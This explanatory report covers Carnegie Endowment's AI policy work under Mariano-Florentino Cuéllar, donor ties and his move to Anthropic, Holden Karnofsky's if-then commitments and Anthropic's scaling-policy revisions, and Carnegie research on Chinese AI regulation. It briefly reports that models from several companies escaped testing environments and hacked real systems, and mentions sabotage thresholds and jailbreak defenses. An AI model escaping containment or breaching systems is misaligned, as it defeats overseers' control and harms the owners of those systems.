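# The Carnegie Endowment and AI Governance under Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, 2021–2026

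## What did Carnegie build in AI policy under Cuéllar, and what ties did it have to AI companies?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Andrew Carnegie created it in 1910, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2022), and it now also runs centers in Brussels, Berlin, Beirut, New Delhi and Singapore. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was its president from November 2021 to June 2026. In those years the endowment hired researchers to study AI and opened an office in Silicon Valley. Cuéllar also co-led a report for California's governor on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In August 2026 he went to work for Anthropic, which builds such models.

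Carnegie is a think tank, which does research on public policy for the people who make it. For most of its history, it distributed that research on paper. In *Mission over Model*, its senior vice president, Dan Baer (2026), recalled printing reports, dropping them off at Senate offices and mailing them to the Pentagon when good written overviews of policy problems were scarce. Carnegie also hosts "track II" dialogues, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of countries whose governments may find it hard to talk openly. Donors pay for most of this work. The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists $54.6 million in contributions and $17.3 million from the endowment's investments for the year to June 2024.

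Carnegie states in its publications that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views are the authors' own. It therefore has no institutional position on AI. Its AI papers are written by people who work there or did for a while, and these writers are free to disagree with one another and with the president.

### Cuéllar's route to AI

Cuéllar came to AI policy through law and government. He taught at Stanford Law School, directed the university's institute for international studies and its Cyber Initiative, and worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents. Before Carnegie hired him, he co-authored what the Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the first comprehensive study of how federal agencies use AI. According to Anthropic, he began organizing classes on AI at Stanford nearly a decade before he joined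 the company. Pho (2026) wrote in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, a profile for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that Cuéllar was on the path to AI diplomacy before Anthropic existed.

In his first letter as president, in 2021, Cuéllar said he wanted to do more on climate and development, "governing artificial intelligence and our cyber infrastructure", the Global South, and the reform of American institutions. The letter did not single out AI as the main priority.

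### What existed in 2021, and what came after

Carnegie already had a Technology and International Affairs Program when Cuéllar arrived. A few months earlier, it had hired Marjory Blumenthal, a veteran of technology policy at the White House and the RAND Corporation, to direct the program. Her brief covered cybersecurity and systemic risk in the global financial system, cloud computing, and the security of digital finance in poorer countries, but did not include AI as a separate area. Elsewhere at Carnegie, one project examined South Korea's approach to data governance, and another, begun at Carnegie India in 2018, covered privacy and cross-border data flows.

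Cuéllar seems to have inherited the beginnings of Carnegie's oldest AI research, its work on China, and then enlarged it. Matt Sheehan, who lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 according to MIT Technology Review's *Matt Sheehan*, was one of four technology scholars the Asia Program added in a round of investment that Carnegie says began around 2019. By March 2022, four months into Cuéllar's presidency, Sheehan was leading a project on international AI governance, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded that month for two years. He is now a senior fellow and co-directs a China AI Initiative, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*.

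By September 2026 the technology program had changed. Its staff page, the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*, lists AI first among four areas of work, followed by the information environment, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson co-direct the program. Scott Singer co-directs the China AI Initiative with Sheehan and works on U.S.-China dialogue about AI. Sam Winter-Levy studies the geopolitics of AI, Anton Leicht its political economy, and Teddy Tawil both its economics and its geopolitics. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who has since left, covered emerging technology and national security. Jonathan Zittrain and Seth Lazar are nonresident scholars. The program says in the Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence* that its purpose is to anticipate security problems from AI over the next two to five years and the next five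 to ten.

The other addition was Carnegie California, a Palo Alto office that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced in June 2023. Its founding director was Ian Klaus, a specialist in cities and in the diplomacy that cities and states conduct. Cuéllar explained that Carnegie needed to reach "key decisionmakers beyond our nation's capital", and he named democracy, technology and climate as the office's subjects. Technology governance was one of several themes, alongside relations across the Pacific and the role of states and cities in climate policy and migration.

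The California office spent more of its time on AI over the years. In 2024 it ran AI workshops for officials from California, Colorado, Maryland and Utah, who wanted help with bias, misinformation, automation and the use of AI in public services. It now surveys Californians about AI, with a new edition of the survey published in 2026, and lists the state's frontier AI report among its research, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California*. It also gave a platform to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had published a Carnegie paper on if-then commitments in 2024. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) urged policymakers to recognize that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations.

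Parts of Carnegie with no technology remit also began working on AI. Carnegie's annual report for 2024 described a joint paper by people from industry and civil society on how openly developers should release their models, and work to help design a permanent way for the United Nations to host scientific assessments of AI risk. Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe wrote on the European Union's AI strategy. Carnegie India worked on models for national regulation, and the Africa Program held a roundtable on AI governance during the UN General Assembly, which Cuéllar moderated. Annual reports are partly meant to raise money, so the claims that Carnegie "forged", "cemented" and "catalyzed" things may be exaggerated, but the list of activities is good evidence that AI had become a shared subject across the institution by then.

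### How much of Carnegie was this?

Carnegie's technology program turned to AI much more than Carnegie as a whole did. The program had focused on cloud computing and financial cybersecurity, and later put AI at the top of its page.

When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced in January 2026 that Cuéllar would leave, its summary of his presidency began with a task force on nuclear proliferation that he co-chaired. It then listed new programs on climate and global order, expertise on AI, and work on democracy and on India and South Asia. A separate paragraph covered Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which forced Carnegie to close its Moscow center and open one in Berlin. Climate and global order got their own programs, while Carnegie "built expertise" on AI within existing ones.

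Other measures are consistent with this. The 2024 annual report calls AI "a major priority" and gives it one page of about forty, though AI also comes up in the president's letter and the pages on Asia and Africa. Four of the fourteen current staff on the technology program's page have entries that describe research on AI. That is an undercount, because several entries name no subject and Sheehan belongs to the Asia Program. In August 2026, Baer wrote that "several" researchers in a community of nearly 300 study the effects of AI. The program directors' picks of the year's work, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), included a paper on coexistence with North Korea and an essay on prospects for peace in Ukraine.

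Neither Carnegie's accounts nor its tax filings list AI spending separately, so its share of the budget can only be roughly estimated. The filings in ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace* show that total spending rose 37 percent after several flat years, from about $38.5 million in the year to June 2021 to $52.6 million in the year to June 2024. AI was one of many areas that grew. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant for Sheehan's project came to about $300,000 a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of Carnegie's spending in the year to June 2023. Even if all of Carnegie's AI work cost ten times that, it would have been a modest share of total spending.

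### Money from AI companies and AI funders

Carnegie's published donor list for the year to June 2024 gives amounts in ranges and the program each donor supported. The table combines the list's AI-related entries with grants described in three other records, from Longterm Wiki, Good Ventures and the Packard Foundation, each titled *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. The companies' gifts went to programs or to general support, and the list does not link them to particular AI projects.

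| Donor | Amount | When | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $597,717 | March 2022 | Sheehan's AI governance project, two years | Longterm Wiki |
| Tides Foundation | $1 million to $2 million | Year to June 2024 | Technology program, including AI | Carnegie Endowment |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1 million | Year to June 2024 | AI initiatives and dialogues | Carnegie Endowment |
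| Google | $550,000 to $1 million | Year to June 2024 | Technology program and corporate membership | Carnegie Endowment |
| Reid Hoffman | $250,000 to $550,000 | Year to June 2024 | Carnegie California | Carnegie Endowment |
| OpenAI | $100,000 to $250,000 | Year to June 2024 | Technology program | Carnegie Endowment |
| Nvidia | $25,000 to $100,000 | Year to June 2024 | Corporate membership | Carnegie Endowment |
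| Schmidt Futures | $25,000 to $100,000 | Year to June 2024 | Asia Program; it also backed a U.S.-China dialogue on AI | Carnegie Endowment |
| Open Philanthropy | $443,732 | April 2025 | Sheehan's research on AI governance and frontier AI companies, two years | Good Ventures |
| Packard Foundation | $200,000 | 2025 | Benefits and risks of AI for democracy | Packard Foundation |

Google, OpenAI and Nvidia together gave between $675,000 and $1.35 million in 2024, or 1 to 3 percent of that year's contributions. The Indian subsidiaries of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon gave smaller sums to Carnegie India. Anthropic does not appear on the 2024 donor list. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose board Cuéllar was chairing by January 2026, gave between $1 million and $2 million to several programs, including the technology program.

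Carnegie's written rules bar donors from approving drafts, choosing who takes part in a project or influencing its findings, and bar Carnegie from accepting money that comes with a quid pro quo. Its technology program also says that a century of independence will "insulate us from the industry and government capture" that constrains others. The figures make that believable for Carnegie as a whole, because no AI company gives enough for Carnegie to fear losing the gift. It is harder to judge for the technology program, because Google and OpenAI both gave to it directly and, without a published budget for the program, there is no way to tell how much it depends on their money.

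### Cuéllar's own positions

The donor rules do not cover the president's outside posts, and Cuéllar held several. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar* lists a seat on the board of Inflection AI, the company behind the chatbot Pi, but gives no start date. Reid Hoffman, the donor to Carnegie California, co-founded Inflection. Carnegie's list names the office that received his gift but gives no further purpose, so the overlap does not prove a connection between the gift and the board seat. The biography also lists a seat at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build safer AI.

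On January 15, 2026, Carnegie announced that Cuéllar would step down that summer and return to Stanford to run a research center and a scholarship program. Six days later, Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises it on its public-benefit mission, which Anthropic defines as a safe transition through transformative AI. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and trustees have no financial stake in the company.

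Cuéllar remained president of Carnegie until June, so for about five months he led an institution whose researchers had a grant to study frontier AI companies while he sat on the body that selects the directors of one. Both organizations disclosed the appointment. Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in the company, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they can still come to share the company's view of its problems or later go to work there.

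On August 4, 2026, Anthropic named Cuéllar its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations. To take the job, he left the Trust, which he had joined a little over six months earlier. Dastin (2026) wrote for Reuters, in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, that Cuéllar would report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that the four-person Trust would look for a successor. Part of his task was to repair relations with the Trump administration. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses, and the government had temporarily barred the company from selling its strongest models to foreigners.

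Dastin also noted that the California report Cuéllar co-led in 2025 had informed SB 53, a state law on frontier AI developers that Anthropic endorsed. Cuéllar worked on the report before his appointment to the Trust. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass and a friend of Cuéllar's, told Reuters he would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. Cuéllar explained the move by saying that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that there was "no more consequential place" to work on that than Anthropic.

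### Carnegie after Cuéllar

Avril Haines became Carnegie's eleventh president on September 28, 2026. She was U.S. Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, and earlier served under President Obama as deputy director of the CIA and principal deputy national security adviser. When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment in June, she named "rapid technological change" first among the world's problems, before intensifying conflicts and struggling institutions, but did not mention AI by name.

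Baer's essay, published the day after Anthropic announced its hire, is the fullest statement from Carnegie's leadership since Cuéllar left. It discusses how AI will affect Carnegie itself. Baer wrote that donors have begun to expect more output for the same money because they assume a report that once took six months should now take far less time. He thinks they are wrong and that Carnegie may end up publishing less. Explainers, such as a primer on the obstacles to peace in the Balkans, used to be a contribution because nobody else had written one, but a language model can now produce something similar on request. He would rather have researchers do fieldwork, challenge the prevailing view and give readers a way to organize what they already know. He calls these ideas "emergent intuitions" and holds them weakly. He was a little more definite about AI as a diplomatic subject, writing that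 at track II meetings over the previous two years he had noticed American and Chinese experts beginning to talk about some of the same questions.

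## How do Holden Karnofsky's if-then commitments work, and have they held up?

Holden Karnofsky wrote *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a visiting scholar at Carnegie California. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, develop the idea and pitch it to companies, and the paper explained it to people who had not been part of those private discussions. Under an if-then commitment, an AI developer or a regulator decides in advance that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who think they will never arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model comes near the capability.

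Karnofsky disclosed at the end of the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The conflict is direct because Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and Karnofsky presented it as an early example alongside those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he also wrote that the companies should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose.

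### The main example

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make them, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the expertise barrier for anyone with access to it. The tripwire, the capability that triggers the commitment, is therefore the ability to advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. He had in mind someone with a college education and moderate time and money, but no relevant training.

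A developer whose model has this capability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. The same reasoning might rule out publishing the weights, but Karnofsky left that question open because openly released models also have large benefits.

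### How to tell when a model is close

The "if" part depends on capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something specific. The ideal test would give some amateurs the model, give others only textbooks and a search engine, and count how many in each group succeeded in making the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Such studies are slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future model and answer participants' questions by instant message. This shows where expert help makes the most difference, and the transcripts can be used to build automated tests. The quickest tests ask a model questions about chemistry and biology, as most evaluations did in 2024.

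Quick tests provide much better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that does well may still be far from the tripwire. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it poorly, or overrate it because it has memorized similar problems.

To address some of this, Karnofsky proposed a safety buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Anthropic's first policy quantified such a buffer. The company would test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much training has gone into a model, and would aim for a sixfold buffer so that training could continue safely during testing. In October 2024, a month after Karnofsky's paper appeared, Anthropic dropped the sixfold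 figure. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

### From voluntary promises to law

Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as a step toward regulation. In the timeline he sketched, companies, governments and civil society groups would spend a year or two publishing them and learning which tests and protections were practical. Formal industry standards and third-party audits would come next. Perhaps two years after the paper, policymakers could begin to write regulations based on the commitments that had worked.

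In the meantime, a careless company might overtake a careful one that has stopped. Karnofsky therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the system was close to building a more capable model. Under the wording he cited from METR, the company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, and then make the embarrassing admission to its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

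Karnofsky acknowledged several limits to the idea. Companies had been publishing such policies for only a year, and many of their tests and protections might soon look ill-conceived. No test could fully rule out that a model had a tripwire capability. Commitments made in advance suit a small number of discrete catastrophes but are poorly suited to harms that build up over many small incidents. They may also miss dangers nobody has thought of. He doubted that voluntary promises would hold companies back for long once racing ahead became very profitable.

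### Six tripwires

That December, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six tripwires in a sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. The protections against them also had to be difficult enough to need advance preparation, since a developer can adopt easy ones without it.

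Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it lacked the capability, so its developer should arguably act as though the model might have it.

| Tripwire capability | What could go wrong | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon | Many more people could carry out a catastrophic attack | Amateurs try harmless tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
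| Raising a mid-level state weapons program to the standard of top experts | More states could secretly develop advanced weapons | Less experienced specialists try safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the top tier | Attacks on power and water plants, large-scale theft of secrets | Specialists attack the systems of partners who have agreed to it |
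| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software vulnerabilities | More attacks than defenders can handle | Vulnerability researchers measure whether the model raises their rate of discovery |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Systematic manipulation of elections | Persuasion experts try to beat the best known cost per vote changed |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Progress too fast for safeguards, or a sudden lead for one company or country | Models try real AI research tasks, and developers watch for faster overall progress |

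Karnofsky thought the case for very high damages was probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. As of July 2026, Anthropic's policy has thresholds for both kinds of weapons work, for automated research, and for models that might sabotage high-stakes work, but none for cyber operations or persuasion.

### The first real trigger

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main focus. That May, the company activated stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

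Anthropic acted on a warning sign without waiting for proof, which was close to what the Carnegie paper had recommended. Karnofsky thinks the policy also led the company to build defenses it would not otherwise have built against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules. These defenses include classifiers that screen requests and answers for signs of weapons work. He is less sure that the results justified the effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen weights took attention away from ordinary security. Karnofsky is an insider judging a policy he helped create, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it.

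The policy's next levels were much harder to meet. People generally took them to require protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models could plausibly reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protections in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

Determining which thresholds a model had crossed was also becoming harder. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such judgments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company removed that threshold.

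### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP, whose development Karnofsky had led. The previous edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable, even if nobody else did. Anthropic removed that language, as Williams and Freund explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. It also turned some of its own future obligations, such as security against state-level thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

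In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It kept its existing protections and some conditional commitments to delay. If Anthropic develops what it calls a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will also delay as needed to match them. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals fell short, while the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will exceed if rivals do or if it is well ahead.

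Karnofsky defended the change partly by arguing that the old policy created bad incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to pause unilaterally, so it was under heavy pressure to conclude that the model had not. He felt that pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. The new policy's conditional delays do not entirely remove the problem, because Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model is "highly capable".

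His argument about evidence came from experience with weapons evaluations. He had once imagined a recognizable line that a company would cross while there was still time to prevent serious harm, but late enough to persuade governments to act. Instead, he found a wide range of situations in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince outsiders that it is high. He thinks a company that paused in such a situation would look alarmist and achieve little.

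He also believed that rivals would not stop if Anthropic did, and that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat its pause as an opportunity. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the policy, saying that if only the careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. It had also been a known objection to if-then commitments from the start.

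### A broken promise?

Some critics accused Anthropic of making its commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund largely agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it, and they understand why people might now doubt its newer commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

Anthropic's best defense is that its policy always had an escape clause. In 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor whose work was likely to bring imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The original exception was so narrow that people had good reason to take the commitment as a promise to pause.

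Whether Karnofsky changed his mind is a separate dispute. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he wanted the policies to push companies to prepare, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The Carnegie papers partly support him, since in them he doubted that voluntary promises would hold and recommended an escape clause. But in both papers he defined an if-then commitment to include delay, and in the first he wrote that Anthropic's policy "commits to pause" as needed. By February 2025, two months after the second paper, he was pushing for what became version 3.0. He acknowledges that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once thought, and that had he known this in 2023, he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy. His goals seem to have changed little, but he had clearly lost confidence that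 promising a pause would achieve them.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports. They argue that if the main problem is that rivals will not cooperate, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they would rather it be honest about this than keep a commitment it would not follow. They expect the overall effect to depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and what its competitors do.

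Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, without restoring the old commitment. In April it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Cuéllar then sat, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic has also met some of the roadmap's goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, nearly three months ahead of its target. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself, which is the weakness Williams and Freund see in the new arrangement.

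Voluntary commitments have shaped regulation partly as Karnofsky hoped. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and lawmakers drew on them for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But Karnofsky observed at the time that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause when they were missing. Companies still decided for themselves what they would do when a commitment was triggered.

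### Amodei's proposal

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the pause followed a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Anthropic also put off training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

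These delays show that a leading company will sometimes hold back without a rule forcing it to, but not that it would accept a long pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026) added in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the model behind this estimate probably slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost the company much.

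Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlined legislation that would let the government block the release, training and internal use of frontier models that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a well-defined administrative process. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had asked only for a power to "block or deter the deployment" of such models. Amodei also proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called wholly inadequate.

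Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He said development could be slowed by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Johnson reported that Amodei was more enthusiastic about blocking models because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. This is essentially an if-then commitment enforced by the government. Karnofsky had hoped in 2024 that voluntary promises would lead to such enforcement.

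A law would bind Anthropic's American rivals as well. Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, so companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models. But officials would still face the grey zone, where nobody can show a model to be either safe or dangerous. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block models anyway, but he expects contested judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He would rather limit the computing power available for AI research, because officials could apply that rule without deciding how dangerous a particular model is.

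## What have Carnegie's researchers found about China's AI policy and the prospects for international agreement?

The law Amodei proposed would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so any lasting limit on frontier development depends partly on what the Chinese government would accept. Carnegie's main work on this comes from Sheehan and Singer's China AI Initiative, which says it combines Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Singer also organizes track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, which give him good access but also a professional interest in such talks being worthwhile.

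### How China makes its AI rules

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found little sign that President Xi Jinping had shaped the details of China's AI regulations. Xi had set broad goals, such as making AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and left others to work out what they meant. Sheehan reached this conclusion by tracing the terms and requirements in the finished regulations back through state media, scholarship and official documents. He disputed two assumptions that foreign commentators often make, that Xi dictates the regulations and that the regulations mean nothing because the Communist Party can ignore them.

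Sheehan describes the process as a funnel with four layers. A new technology or a scandal creates a problem, and party ideology shapes how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and the bureaucracy writes the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between these layers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator whose main job is controlling online content, has led most of the drafting. It has limited technical expertise, so it relies on legal scholars and technical experts from universities and companies, and on outside bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

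A second paper by Sheehan, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), describes how the regulations are usually drafted. One CAC bureau writes the text, and the agency may consult more than a hundred experts. Other CAC bureaus comment first, then other ministries. The CAC then publishes a draft for public comment, revises it and sends it around the ministries again before issuing the final version, often co-signed by other agencies.

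The rules on recommendation algorithms began with the party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app that let software choose what people read. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights, which caused a public outcry. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that this was why the rules also covered workers' pay and rest. Companies had influence too. Tencent's research institute promoted "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted the term but gave it a much broader definition, which Tencent may not have wanted.

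| Regulation | Draft and final version | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August and December 2021 | Promote approved content, let users turn recommendations off, avoid unreasonable price discrimination, protect workers whose schedules algorithms set |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) | January and November 2022 | Watermark the content, review prompts and outputs, block fake news, remind users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
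| Generative AI | April and July 2023 | Assess security, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output; the draft had also demanded accurate training data and answers |

All three also make companies file information about certain algorithms in a government registry and assess their security. Sheehan thinks other countries could learn from reusable tools like these without copying the censorship. He is more cautious about the rules' effects. Delivery companies told the registry that they had loosened their deadlines, but anecdotal evidence suggests that drivers' work remains grueling.

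### Control and growth

The generative AI draft would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which is practically impossible for a model trained on millions of websites. Chinese scholars published proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version reflected many of their suggestions.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to encourage growth when they feel vulnerable. The crackdown on technology companies began in 2020, when China led in facial recognition, and the economy grew 8.4 percent the next year. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, a year in which growth fell to 3.1 percent, regulators softened their rules and delayed a national AI law, which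 Sheehan had expected to complete the regulatory system.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Chinese leaders became more confident about AI while the economy stayed weak, so the theory no longer gives a clear prediction, as Singer and Sheehan acknowledge. It also rests on only three completed periods. Since R1's release, the government has pursued both goals. A plan described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) aims to bring AI applications to 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years. Regulators have also introduced a labelling system for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots, and have begun work on safeguards for AI agents. Fear of unemployment may add to the pressure for control. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that this fear has risen sharply among the public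 and policy experts, and apparently among senior officials.

### Do Chinese leaders worry about catastrophe?

Few of these rules address the dangers that if-then commitments are meant to prevent, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control. In August 2024, however, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) argued that Chinese elites were taking such dangers more seriously.

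His best evidence comes from Chinese scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, who had led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that a self-improving system would be catastrophic without countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western researchers in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Chinese universities were also publishing more technical safety research, though leading Chinese companies published relatively little.

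The evidence about political leaders was weaker. In July 2024 the Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major document. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so such phrases can refer to anything from rogue AI to censorship. Sheehan inferred that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, because the passage also covered disasters and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. But an official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, and did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that concern Western safety researchers. Sheehan concluded that the party planned to do something about AI safety, but that outsiders could not yet tell which risks it had in mind.

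Seven months later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, their counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found that the association was a coalition of existing bodies, centered on Tsinghua University, and that its main function was to represent China abroad. Some members tested models, but the association itself did not. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year.

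Singer and colleagues believe the founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government supported them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They still saw signs of influence within China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version of the safety commitments developers had made at a summit in Seoul. In April 2025 a Politburo study session called for systems to monitor AI risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. This was more specific than the 2024 document, but fell well short of requiring tests for dangerous capabilities.

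### Where Chinese researchers work

People trained in China also do much of the leading AI research in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

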